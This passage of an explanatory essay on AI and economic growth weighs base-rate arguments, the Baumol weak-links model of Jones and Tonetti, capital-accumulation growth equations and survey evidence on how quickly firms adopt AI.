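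Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same argument to dismiss 3 percent growth, and would have been wrong. He also proposed counting only growth rates that lasted long enough for output to double several times, which excludes arbitrarily low starting points and partly answers the objection. His first reply is weaker because he chose a date shortly before growth took off. In nearly every other century, an economist who dismissed a tenfold increase would have been right about the next hundred years, so the example shows that an unprecedented growth rate is possible but not that it is likely.

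The reviewer, Benjamin Jones, also noted that 25 years of 30 percent annual growth would make people about 700 times as rich, while all of history so far has raised American incomes to about 100 times subsistence. Davidson answered that much past progress went into feeding more people rather than making each one richer, and that ten years at 30 percent would be closer to repeating the past century's progress. Jones conceded that he may have overstated the comparison and that such growth would more plausibly last for a limited period, perhaps a decade, than be sustained. Davidson later acknowledged that two reviewers gave explosive growth much lower odds than he did, but said he still disagreed with them.

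Some countries have come closer to these rates than the United States ever has. China's GDP grew about 9.5 percent a year from 1979 to 2018. Besiroglu cites such cases as evidence against ruling out fast growth, and they do show that a large society can change that quickly. But China could copy technologies that richer countries had already invented, while the United States would have to invent most of what it needed to grow as fast.

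### Choosing what to compare AI with

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases, so it depends on which cases are counted. The record of 2 percent growth covers 150 years but only a few major technologies, which makes it weaker evidence than its length suggests. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has not happened in $n$ trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is $1/(n+2)$. If electricity, cars, computers and the internet count as four trials, the chance that AI raises growth well above 2 percent is one in six. Counting each of the 150 years as a trial instead gives about a 6 percent chance that growth breaks away from the trend in the next ten years.

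Neither number is very reliable, but both are well above zero. Critics of the acceleration argument are right that it depends on one or two events, but the case for 2 percent depends on only a few more.

Both calculations also assume that AI is the same kind of technology as electricity and computers. Clancy thinks it is, since machines have been taking over mental work at least since books replaced some face-to-face teaching. He notes that growth stayed steady even as rising wages gave companies stronger reasons to automate. If AI likewise takes over some tasks and leaves people to do the rest, the record of 2 percent growth is strong evidence against double-digit growth, and anyone who forecasts double-digit growth should have very good reasons.

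If AI can replace human labor in general, the record of two-percent growth is weak evidence of its effects, because no technology in that period did so. The older record is a better comparison because it includes a period when the labor force grew with output. The comparison is not close, however, because children took many years to become workers, while factories might produce AI workers in months. It gives some reason to expect faster growth, but doesn't indicate whether the rate would be 5 percent or 30 percent.

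Economic data could show which comparison fits before growth changes. Nordhaus proposed seven tests of whether a growth acceleration driven by information technology is approaching, such as whether capital's share of income is rising. According to Davidson, five of the tests pointed away from an acceleration, and the other two found trends toward one, but so slow that it would arrive around 2100. The data ended in 2014, so the results cover computers and the internet but not current AI.

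The record of 2 percent growth therefore supports economists' forecasts for this decade better than their forecasts for the late 2040s. Economists in the five-group survey forecast only 3.5 percent growth for that later period, even in the rapid scenario. Past growth can't justify such a small increase, because no earlier technology was nearly as capable as the AI in that scenario. To defend their forecast, economists need to explain why something else, such as the tasks AI still couldn't do, would limit growth even if AI were very capable.

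## Growth models and tasks that stay hard to automate

Coey thinks economists and AI optimists disagree largely because economists regard tasks that stay hard to automate as a serious limit on growth.

### Bottlenecks and the Baumol effect

Washing a load of laundry by hand might take two hours and folding it half an hour, so someone with two and a half hours can finish one load. If a machine does the washing, the same person can fold five loads in that time. A faster machine would not help further, because folding already takes up all the person's time, making it the bottleneck, or weak link.

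If a washing machine makes someone who still has to fold the laundry five times as productive, that gain happens only once. After that, the number of loads they finish can grow only as fast as they get better at folding.

Bottlenecks also change what people spend money on. A barber today gives about as many haircuts in an hour as fifty years ago, while a factory worker makes far more televisions. Barbers' pay still has to rise with factory pay, or nobody would become a barber, so haircuts become expensive compared with televisions. People who want both then spend a larger share of their money on haircuts.

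This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol, and it slows overall growth. Suppose people spend half their money on goods, whose production grows 10 percent a year, and half on services, which grow 1 percent a year. The economy then grows 5.5 percent a year. Once goods are so cheap that they make up only a tenth of spending, it grows 1.9 percent, although neither sector has slowed. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the idea to AI in 2019, suggesting that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

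Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

In a talk of the same title, Jones applied this to jobs. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Radiologists do more than read scans, so software that reads scans can make the rest of their work more valuable. Jones expects Uber drivers to fare worse, because AI could take over every part of their job.

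### What free tasks are worth

The elasticity of substitution, written $e$, measures how easily one task can replace another. If a task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to others, people use it $e$ percent more relative to those other tasks. When $e$ is below one, they spend a smaller share of their money on the task that became cheaper, as with televisions.

Economists often combine tasks into total output $Y$ with this formula:

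$$Y=\left(\alpha_1 Y_1^{\frac{e-1}{e}}+\alpha_2 Y_2^{\frac{e-1}{e}}\right)^{\frac{e}{e-1}}$$

Here $Y_1$ is the amount of work done on tasks that AI will make free, $Y_2$ is the amount done on all other tasks, and the $\alpha$s are fixed weights. If $e$ is below one, the exponent $(e-1)/e$ is negative. As AI makes $Y_1$ unlimited, the first term therefore shrinks to zero, and output depends only on $Y_2$. If the free tasks used to make up a share $s$ of the economy, output rises by a factor of

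$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{e}{1-e}}$$

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this formula to software, which is about 2 percent of the US economy, and to cognitive work worth a third of the economy. Unlimited free software would make the country about 2 percent richer if $e$ is 0.5, and less if $e$ is lower. In another of Jones's examples, AI replaces half of all economic inputs and output rises 19 percent, which is what the formula gives if $e$ is 0.2. That example is reported in Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay.

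| Tasks that become free | Share of the economy | Elasticity | Gain if other work stays the same | Gain if all freed resources move to other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.5 | 2% | 4% |
| Cognitive work | One third | 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| Half of all inputs | One half | 0.2 | 19% | 138% |
| Half of all inputs | One half | 0.5 | 100% | 300% |

Jones and Tonetti give 18 percent for cognitive work, slightly less than their formula does.

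The formula keeps the amount of other work fixed, as if the owner of the washing machine still folded only one load. But if AI did all cognitive work, millions of people could move to other tasks, which the last column takes into account. If they and their equipment were just as productive in those tasks, the exponent would be $1/(1-e)$ instead of $e/(1-e)$, and the gain from replacing half of all inputs would be 138 percent instead of 19.

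The last column is an upper limit because retraining takes time and a lawyer may not be good at an electrician's work. But Jones's 19 percent is still a poor guide to what would happen over a decade or two, when many people could change jobs. The simulations by Jones and Tonetti do include this movement of workers.

### Evidence on the elasticity

The elasticity of substitution between tasks is hard to measure, so Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. One review of this research puts the average elasticity at 0.3, and two recent studies find values between 0.4 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than these estimates. When machines get cheaper, firms also give them tasks that people used to do, which makes workers and machines look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves.

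A second piece of evidence is that computers' share of US business income fell even as computing power grew enormously, as an elasticity below one predicts. The share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0 percent. The data predate most of the recent spending on AI data centers.

Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 in their January 2026 draft and 0.3 in March. By July the figure was 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). All three values are defensible readings of the evidence, but in the table above, the gain from replacing half of all inputs is 19 percent when $e$ is 0.2 and 100 percent when $e$ is 0.5.

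The elasticity may also be higher in the long run, because people find ways around a scarce task. Someone with little time to fold shirts can hang them instead, and a builder short of electricians can order prewired walls.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a machine or a person does each task, whichever is cheaper. Machines improve faster than people, so they gradually take over more tasks. When a machine first takes over a task, it costs the same as the worker it replaces, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, as productivity at that task grows at the machines' faster rate.

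To measure how quickly machines took over tasks in the past, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list a hundred or more essential tasks in each sector and estimate how automated each one was in different years. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks across American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official productivity data and found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, business TFP would have grown about 0.2 percent a year instead of 1.2. Past growth therefore came mostly from automation, so economists who expect little growth from AI can't argue that automation never mattered much.

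The simulations start in 2020 and add research, which uses part of the economy's output and produces ideas that improve machines a lot and people a little. Ideas get harder to find over time. The table shows results from three versions at 20-year intervals, taken from the charts' labels.

| | January draft | March draft | Jones's May talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person above trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
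| Above trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Above trend in 2080 | 55% | 35% | 38% |
| Yearly growth in 2040 if all machines improve like computers | – | 9.6% | 13% |

The figure of 4 percent by 2040 compares the simulation with a path on which growth stays at its starting rate, not with a world without AI. Continued automation, including AI, already produces much of the growth on that path. The 4 percent measures only how much growth speeds up, or about 0.2 points a year over two decades.

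It also assumes that AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti added a one-time 25 percent increase in research productivity to the automation already in the simulation. This raised output in 2040 by 22 percent instead of 4 percent, so a fairly modest change to one input made the effect more than five times as large.

The March draft replaces this test with a more dramatic one, in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they did in the computer industry. Output per person grows about 6 percent a year by 2030 and nearly 10 percent by 2040, and becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. But growth in this simulation is already 4.2 percent in 2020, roughly twice the actual rate, so the dates are too early even if the rest of the simulation is right.

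Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strongly it feeds on itself, which Jones and Tonetti measure with a number they call $\Phi$. When output rises by 1 percent, the extra research and automation it funds raise output per person by a further $\Phi$ percent. If $\Phi$ is above one, each round of increases is larger than the last and growth explodes. The January draft put $\Phi$ at 1.40, which implies an explosion, though a rough calculation suggests it would take 178 years. The March draft puts $\Phi$ at 0.95, so growth instead rises very slowly toward 19 percent a year.

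That reversal has little bearing on growth in the 2030s or 2040s, because the simulated paths for the next few decades look much the same with or without an eventual explosion. The inputs printed in the March draft also give 1.13 rather than the result it states, because a step that should produce 0.41 appears as 0.36.

A bigger weakness is that Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to measure past automation, which they called the weak link in their results. If machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and most of the evidence that automation drove past growth would disappear.

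### Growth when machines can do every task

Technologists who forecast very fast growth usually have a different model in mind, in which machines can do every task and the economy grows by building more of them.

Suppose the economy invests a share $k$ of its output, its machines and buildings are worth $v$ times its yearly output, and a share $d$ of them wears out each year. Investment is then $k/v$ of the existing stock, and growth is

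$$g=\frac{k}{v}-d$$

With 25 percent of output invested and 5 percent of capital wearing out each year, growth is 3.3 percent if $v$ is 3 and 20 percent if $v$ is 1.

The equation is old and uncontroversial. Jones and Tonetti use a version of it to set their model's starting point, where investment of 20 percent, depreciation of 5 percent and a $v$ of 2.5 give growth of 3 percent. Full automation changes how $v$ behaves. In today's economy, a country that invests more soon has too few workers for its machines. Each new machine then adds less output, so $v$ rises and growth returns to its old rate. If machines need no workers, each new one adds as much output as the last, and higher investment raises growth permanently.

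So full automation doesn't guarantee explosive growth. At a $v$ of 3, close to the ratio in the simulations above, growth would be 3.3 percent, about what the surveyed economists expect from rapid AI progress. Growth of 20 percent would require a $v$ of about 1, with machines producing about three times as much relative to their cost. That may be realistic for AI. For example, a robot that costs $50,000 and does work worth $50,000 a year has a $v$ of 1.

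Faster depreciation also lowers growth, and computer chips become obsolete much faster than buildings. If 20 percent of capital wore out each year instead of 5 percent, growth with a $v$ of 1 would be 5 percent instead of 20.

Some inputs also stay scarce even if no task needs a person. Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Such limits must eventually slow growth, but their existence doesn't show whether that would happen at 5 percent growth or at 50. Investment can relieve an energy bottleneck, for example, because machines could build more power plants.

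### When AI also does research

The calculation so far assumes that machines never improve. If research makes them more productive, $v$ falls and growth speeds up. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in American business improve by about 4 percent a year. At that pace, $v$ would fall from 3 to 1 in 27 years. At the computer industry's pace, about 10 percent a year, the same fall would take 11 years.

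Output would also grow faster than the number of machines, because each machine would produce more. In the first case, growth would start at around 7 percent a year and reach about 24 percent after 27 years. If AI systems did the research, that time could be shorter, because a larger economy could run more of these systems, which would improve the machines faster.

Aghion and colleagues found that growth could explode if AI fully automated both ordinary production and research. Jones and Tonetti note that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose 2023 paper reviews the arguments for explosive growth, have also raised this possibility. Few dispute the result itself, but economists who doubt explosive growth mostly doubt that full automation is realistic, because research has its own bottlenecks, such as physical experiments. Even if AI did 95 percent of the work of developing a drug, the clinical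 trial would still take years.

Partial automation can also produce very fast growth for a while. In GATE, Epoch AI's model, growth may exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. This is consistent with the bottleneck formula, which gives the total gain, not how quickly it arrives. Suppose AI makes 30 percent of the economy's tasks free, $e$ is 0.5 and all the freed resources move to other work. Output then doubles, so growth is nearly 20 percent a year if this takes four years and 2.4 percent if it takes thirty. GATE reaches 30 percent automation quickly because it assumes enormous investment in computing.

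### Objections to the weak-links model

Coey argues that Jones and Tonetti's model contains nothing specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognized its main parts ten years ago. Jones and Tonetti have since added the simulation based on the computer industry, which addresses part of this criticism, but Coey's more detailed objections still apply.

One objection, from Coey, is that the model treats research as a single pool of ideas that improves machines at all tasks together, whereas companies would direct research toward the bottlenecks, where a breakthrough would be most profitable. Jones himself notes that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. But companies had the same incentive in the past, and the historical data already include whatever they achieved. Coey's objection is strongest if AI makes the incentive much larger, as it would when a few remaining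 tasks account for most of the economy's costs.

Coey also suggests adding to the model digital workers that companies could create by investing in AI. These would ease the model's main limit on growth, the slow growth of human labor. But a digital worker that companies can buy is much like a machine in the model. It would speed up growth only if it could do tasks that other machines can't, so this objection amounts to a prediction about what AI will be able to do.

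A third objection is that, in the model, a person or a machine does each task alone, so people never work with AI. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their remaining tasks by only 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by judgment. If AI helped nurses and electricians improve by 3 percent a year, growth would never fall below about 3 percent, even if machines never fully took over that work.

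Bayesian Investor goes further and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The blogger attributes almost all of the disagreement with Jones to when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. Jones thinks that for several decades people will still do some jobs, such as caring for a confused dementia patient at night or rewiring a renovated building. The blogger expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that growth requires.

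The blogger argues that the elasticity would then stop mattering, because the remaining weak links would no longer be human labor. This is only partly right, because the same formula applies to any scarce input. A shortage of energy or land could hold back output just as a shortage of nurses could. The elasticity matters less only if machines can produce more of whatever is scarce.

The blogger also thinks an economy could grow very fast without automating jobs like dementia care. Factories and power plants could multiply without that automation, but GDP includes care, and care takes up a larger share of spending as everything else gets cheaper (the Baumol effect). Slow progress in care would therefore hold back GDP growth unless investment took up most of the economy.

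In their debate, Clancy argued that automation may only keep growth steady, while Besiroglu argued for explosive growth. Both can be right, because Clancy's argument applies to an economy that still has many tasks left for people and Besiroglu's applies to one that has almost none.

### How quickly the last tasks go

The speed of automation can connect the two models. In Jones and Tonetti, if capital's share of income is stable and other sources of productivity growth are negligible, growth in output per person is

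$$g = h+\frac{x}{1-e}$$

Here $h$ is how fast people improve at their tasks, and $x$ is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The table uses their March values, 0.5 percent for $h$ and 0.3 for $e$.

| Growth in output per person | Remaining tasks that machines must take over each year |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1.8% |
| 6.5% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 13.7% |

Since 1950, machines have taken over about 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did in American business each year. In the computer industry, the rate since 1987 has been 4.2 percent. To produce 20 percent growth, machines would have to take over tasks across the whole economy more than three times as fast as they did in the computer industry, which means half of the remaining human work would pass to machines every five years. That is a demanding requirement, but people can check it against evidence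 about AI and robots, whereas a forecast of 20 percent growth is hard to judge on its own.

Jones cites self-driving cars as a reason to expect slower progress, because more than 20 years have passed since DARPA, a US defense research agency, held its 2005 race for them. Bayesian Investor replies that AI systems can now learn many different tasks without separate development for each, and that Jones's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show this change.

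Tasks that can never be automated would eventually end explosive growth, but it could last for a decade first if the other tasks were automated quickly enough. Suppose people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, as in one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations. Starting from the 19 percent that people still did in 2023, automation would take more than a century to reach that limit at its historical rate. At the rate needed for 20 percent growth, it would take less than 14 years. Output per person would by then be about 15 times as high, and growth would fall toward 0.5 percent.

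This makes the surveyed economists' forecast for the late 2040s harder to defend. If the population grows by half a percent a year, their forecast of 3.5 percent growth under rapid AI progress means 3 percent per person. In this model, that requires machines to take over tasks only about as fast as they have since 1950, even though AI in that scenario surpassed humans at most tasks in 2030. Growth could be that low if, by 2045, machines had already taken over nearly every task they could. But growth would then have been much faster for a time in the 2030s or early 2040s, which the survey did not cover.

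## Adoption studies and the charge against technologists

In Jones and Tonetti's growth model, a machine takes over a task as soon as it is cheaper than a person. Real firms often take years to switch. Critics say technologists leave out this delay when they forecast economic growth from what AI can do.

### The charge

Computer scientists as well as economists make this charge, and Narayanan and Kapoor, both at Princeton, have made it most fully. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they expect its economic effects to be slow, "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, a blog post about their assumptions).

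Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its economic effects into stages. Jotwell, a legal scholarship review site, illustrates the stages with law firms. Creating a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms in general to use the tool is diffusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also separate the time people need to learn a tool from the time organizations and laws need to change, and consider the second much harder to predict. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing it are obvious.

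They think a better model does little to shorten the later stages, because the obstacles lie outside the AI system. They would expect slow effects even if AI learned to improve itself, though they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong in that case. *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses a piece in which the trading firm Citadel Securities also argues that AI may speed up its own development without speeding up its adoption.

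The economist Tyler Cowen reaches a similar conclusion in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). He is about as optimistic about the technology as the people he hears from, many of whom work on it, yet he expects it to raise annual growth by only half a percentage point, an estimate he calls very much a guess. He argues that much of GDP comes from government and subsidized sectors that adopt new tools slowly, and he points to university faculty senates as an example. Like Amodei, he notes that new drugs would still have to wait for approval.

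Cowen also expects people to become the weakest members of any team that includes AI, so that much of a smarter model's extra ability is wasted. This is the bottleneck argument applied to organizations. He told *The Economist* that energy, regulation, a lack of data or "institutional sluggishness" could each limit the benefits of AI more as it gets stronger, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025).

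If these critics are right, knowing a lot about AI doesn't help much in forecasting growth. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes over whether AI will transform society rest mostly on beliefs about how technology has changed in the past, much less on technical knowledge.

Taken literally, though, the charge is unfair to many technologists. Amodei allows for a delay between powerful AI and the revenue it produces, and AI experts in the five-group survey also raised slow diffusion, the reason economists cited most. The disagreement is about how long the delay will be.

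### Why factories took forty years to electrify

Thomas Edison filed his patent for the light bulb around 1880, but it took until 1925 for more than half of US households and factories to have electricity, according to *What Will the “Electrification” of AI Look Like?*, which draws on an interview with the economist Avi Goldfarb.

The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the engine with a big electric motor but kept the shafts. This produced almost no measurable gain in productivity, as *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* recounts.

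The gains came when factories gave every machine its own small motor. Without the heavy shafts, a factory could be a light, single-story building, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. But this required a new building, so part of the delay came from owners who sensibly kept using old factories that still made money.

Giving a bank's loan officers a chatbot is something like replacing the steam engine. Redesigning the loan process so that AI handles ordinary applications from start to finish, and staff see only the unusual ones, is more like building the new factory. The redesign could save far more, but the bank would have to change jobs, computer systems and rules about who is responsible for a bad loan.

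Electricity was not unusually slow to spread. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. That average includes many poor countries, so it overstates the likely delay in the United States. Comin and Hobijn also found that newer technologies spread faster than older ones, which supports the technologists.

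Differences between countries matter more for forecasts of world growth, such as GATE's. According to Orrell (2026) in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, the World Bank reports that 23.4 percent of formal Indian firms use AI, compared with 42.7 percent of US firms, and that gaps in skills, electricity and broadband may slow AI's spread.

### How reorganization can hide in the statistics

Reorganizing a firm can also make it look less productive than it is. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper of that name.

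A hypothetical company has 100 workers who produce 100 units of output a year. It assigns 10 of them to spend a year redesigning its procedures around AI. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. The ten workers are producing something valuable, a better way of working, but statisticians mostly don't count that as output, although they would count a new machine. The next year the ten return to their old jobs, and the new procedures raise output to 120. Measured productivity rises by a third that year, although the company is only 20 percent more productive than when it started. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

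This is a good reason not to conclude from flat productivity data that AI has no effect. But the J-curve can't hide a very large effect for long. For half a point of growth to go unmeasured in one year, firms would have to shift an extra 0.5 percent of their output into uncounted work. For ten points, they would have to shift an extra 10 percent, and another 10 percent the next year.

### How many firms and workers use AI

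Estimates of the share of businesses that use AI range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. They differ mainly because they measure different things in different groups of firms (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026).

| Source of the data | What counts as adoption | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, September–October 2026 | Any use in a business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
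| Ramp, September 2026 | A payment for an AI product during the month | 55.9% |
| Executives in four countries, November 2025–January 2026 | An executive says the firm uses AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | An employee says the organization regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

The Census Bureau's survey is the most representative for the United States. Its figure for AI use rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in eleven months, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Older figures are not comparable because the bureau changed its question. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, notes that the share rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, then jumped to about 18 percent when the bureau began asking about every business function instead of only the production of goods and services.

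Most businesses are small, which keeps the Census figure low. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 21 to 24 percent of firms with fewer than 50. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that these firms employed 32 percent of workers.

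McKinsey's figure is high partly because 36 percent of its respondents work at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Ramp, which handles companies' spending, has data only on its own customers. Its index also leaves out free tools, AI features inside other software and how much each business uses AI, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out.

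How much people use AI matters more for growth than how many have tried it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds regularly use AI themselves, but average use is only 1.5 hours a week, about 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

Other workers show a similar pattern. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow" because people use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, though use is growing rapidly.

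Narayanan uses such figures in slides to estimate the gain in productivity. If people use generative AI for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, labor productivity rises by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that AI makes those hours 25 percent more productive. This is a one-time gain, and further gains would require people to use AI for more of their work or to gain more from each hour of use.

Time saved on a task may not raise a firm's output. An employee who writes a report in two hours instead of four saves two hours, but the company produces more only if that time goes into something it can sell. If the report then waits a week for a manager's approval, customers get it no sooner. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) gives this as one reason why experiments find clear gains on individual tasks while productivity data for the whole economy show little change.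 An employee can start using AI in an afternoon, but the firm has to decide to speed up approvals.

### Effects on firms so far

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 percent of executives say AI has not changed sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90 percent say it has not changed employment. The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, and those in the United States expect 2.25 percent. In a later revision, which Orrell summarizes, 78 percent of firms use AI, and executives estimate that it has added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They expect it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three years.

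These executives will decide how quickly their firms adopt AI, and their forecasts fall well within the range economists have published. That is some evidence for the economists' forecasts, at least until 2029. But executives who use AI for an hour and a half a week may not know what it will soon be able to do, and their firms could lose business to new competitors that adopt it faster.

People can also overestimate the gains from AI. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveys US executives, finds that measured productivity gains are smaller than the gains executives perceive. Most adopters rent AI from outside providers and invest little of their own capital. Companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), but AI's effect on productivity is not clear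 in aggregate data. Orrell also reports a finding by Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo that revenue per worker has risen at the seven largest technology companies and stayed flat at the other 493 firms in the S&P 500.

Soto and colleagues compare industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grows faster in the most exposed industries, such as finance and information, but it already did before generative AI. They suggest watching for this gap to widen, which would be better evidence of an AI effect than any single number for the whole economy.

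Adoption may also have been slow because the AI was not good enough. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent over a hundred hours trying to build AI tools for his own work, according to Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh on slow AI take-off* (2025). He rated the models five out of ten on simple language tasks and thought their main flaw was that they could not improve on the job as a person would. He had no committee to persuade or old computer systems to replace. If most firms held back because of the same flaws in the models, better AI would remove the obstacle, and adoption data from 2025 would be a poor guide to the 2030s.

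One example from Narayanan and Kapoor supports both explanations. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. These better models were one click away, so capability was not the obstacle. But when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, use of the reasoning models rose sharply. Habit had kept people from using them, and it mattered much less once users no longer had to switch models themselves.

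### Regulation as a separate brake

A firm's costs of adjusting to AI fall as it learns, but a licensing rule stays in force until someone changes it. Slow learning therefore mostly postpones the gains from AI, while regulation can also reduce them permanently.

The economist Eli Dourado thinks that the main obstacles to higher productivity in some of the largest sectors are regulatory, legal and social, and that better technology does not remove them. In *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, he recalls watching a video over a dial-up modem as a teenager, at about one frame a second, and deciding that online video would never work. He was wrong about the technology, but says he would have been right to predict that online video would not add meaningfully to economic growth.

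In an IMF study of Europe, Florian Misch and colleagues (2025) estimate that rules on who may practice an occupation, on AI safety and on data privacy could together cut AI's productivity gain by over 30 percent. The gain before that cut is only about 1 percent over five years, according to passages that Cunningham quotes. To estimate the cut, Misch and colleagues assumed that exposure would be halved, which they chose as a middle ground.

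A 30 percent cut here removes only about 0.06 percentage points of growth a year, because the gain is small to begin with. If AI would otherwise add 10 points a year, the same percentage cut would remove 3 points and leave 7. Rules like these can't bring a technologist's forecast down to an economist's unless they block tasks that the rest of the economy depends on.

Driverless cars show how regulation works in practice. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). The company says nobody was hurt and that, by its own analysis, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable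 human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles.

A good average record was therefore not enough to keep the cars on freeways. But the ban followed a failure of the technology, so regulators can't be blamed for the whole delay. The ban was also limited. A week later, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

### What technologists reply

Technologists answer that AI does not need the equivalent of new power lines. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) note in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that AI runs on devices people already own and anyone who can type or speak can use it. The share of US employees who use AI at work doubled from 20 to 40 percent in two years. AI reached adoption rates in two years that the internet took around five years to reach.

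Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but that only removes the first delay. They note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, then apparently took about a year to reach 200 million. They agree that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

A second reply is that AI can help with its own adoption. Appel and colleagues credit Korinek with the observation that skilled workers used to figure out how to put new technologies to use, and that AI could now do this. It could, for example, rewrite old software or train employees. Electric motors could not help people adopt them in this way, which is a good reason to expect a shorter delay than in the past.

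How much AI can shorten the delay in adoption depends on what causes it. AI can write the code that connects two databases, but it can't decide which department gives up control of its data. Appel and colleagues warn that some firms may first have to do costly work to modernize their data and collect the information a model needs. Construction and changes in the law are even harder to speed up with software.

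New firms could avoid much of this. McElheran et al. (2025) note that large firms lead in adopting AI, even though established firms face higher adjustment costs. They also find that fast-growing startups are keen users. Yotzov and colleagues find more AI use at younger firms. A startup has no old procedures to replace, just as a company building its first factory in 1920 had no overhead shafts to remove. Startups could displace slower firms, as Bayesian Investor argued about companies run by AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual, but only at first.

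The third reply is that customers are already paying for AI. Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Revenue reflects how much customers use AI, which the Census figures don't measure. The share of businesses using AI rose by less than half in about the same period, so Anthropic's twelvefold growth suggests that many customers are using AI far more heavily.

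Some of that growth came at the expense of rivals, though. In Ramp's data, Anthropic became the AI provider with the most paying customers in 2026, while OpenAI leveled off, so one company's sales growth overstates the whole market's. Revenue also isn't the same as added GDP. An insurer that pays $1 million for AI and saves $1 million on other suppliers still sells the same amount of insurance.

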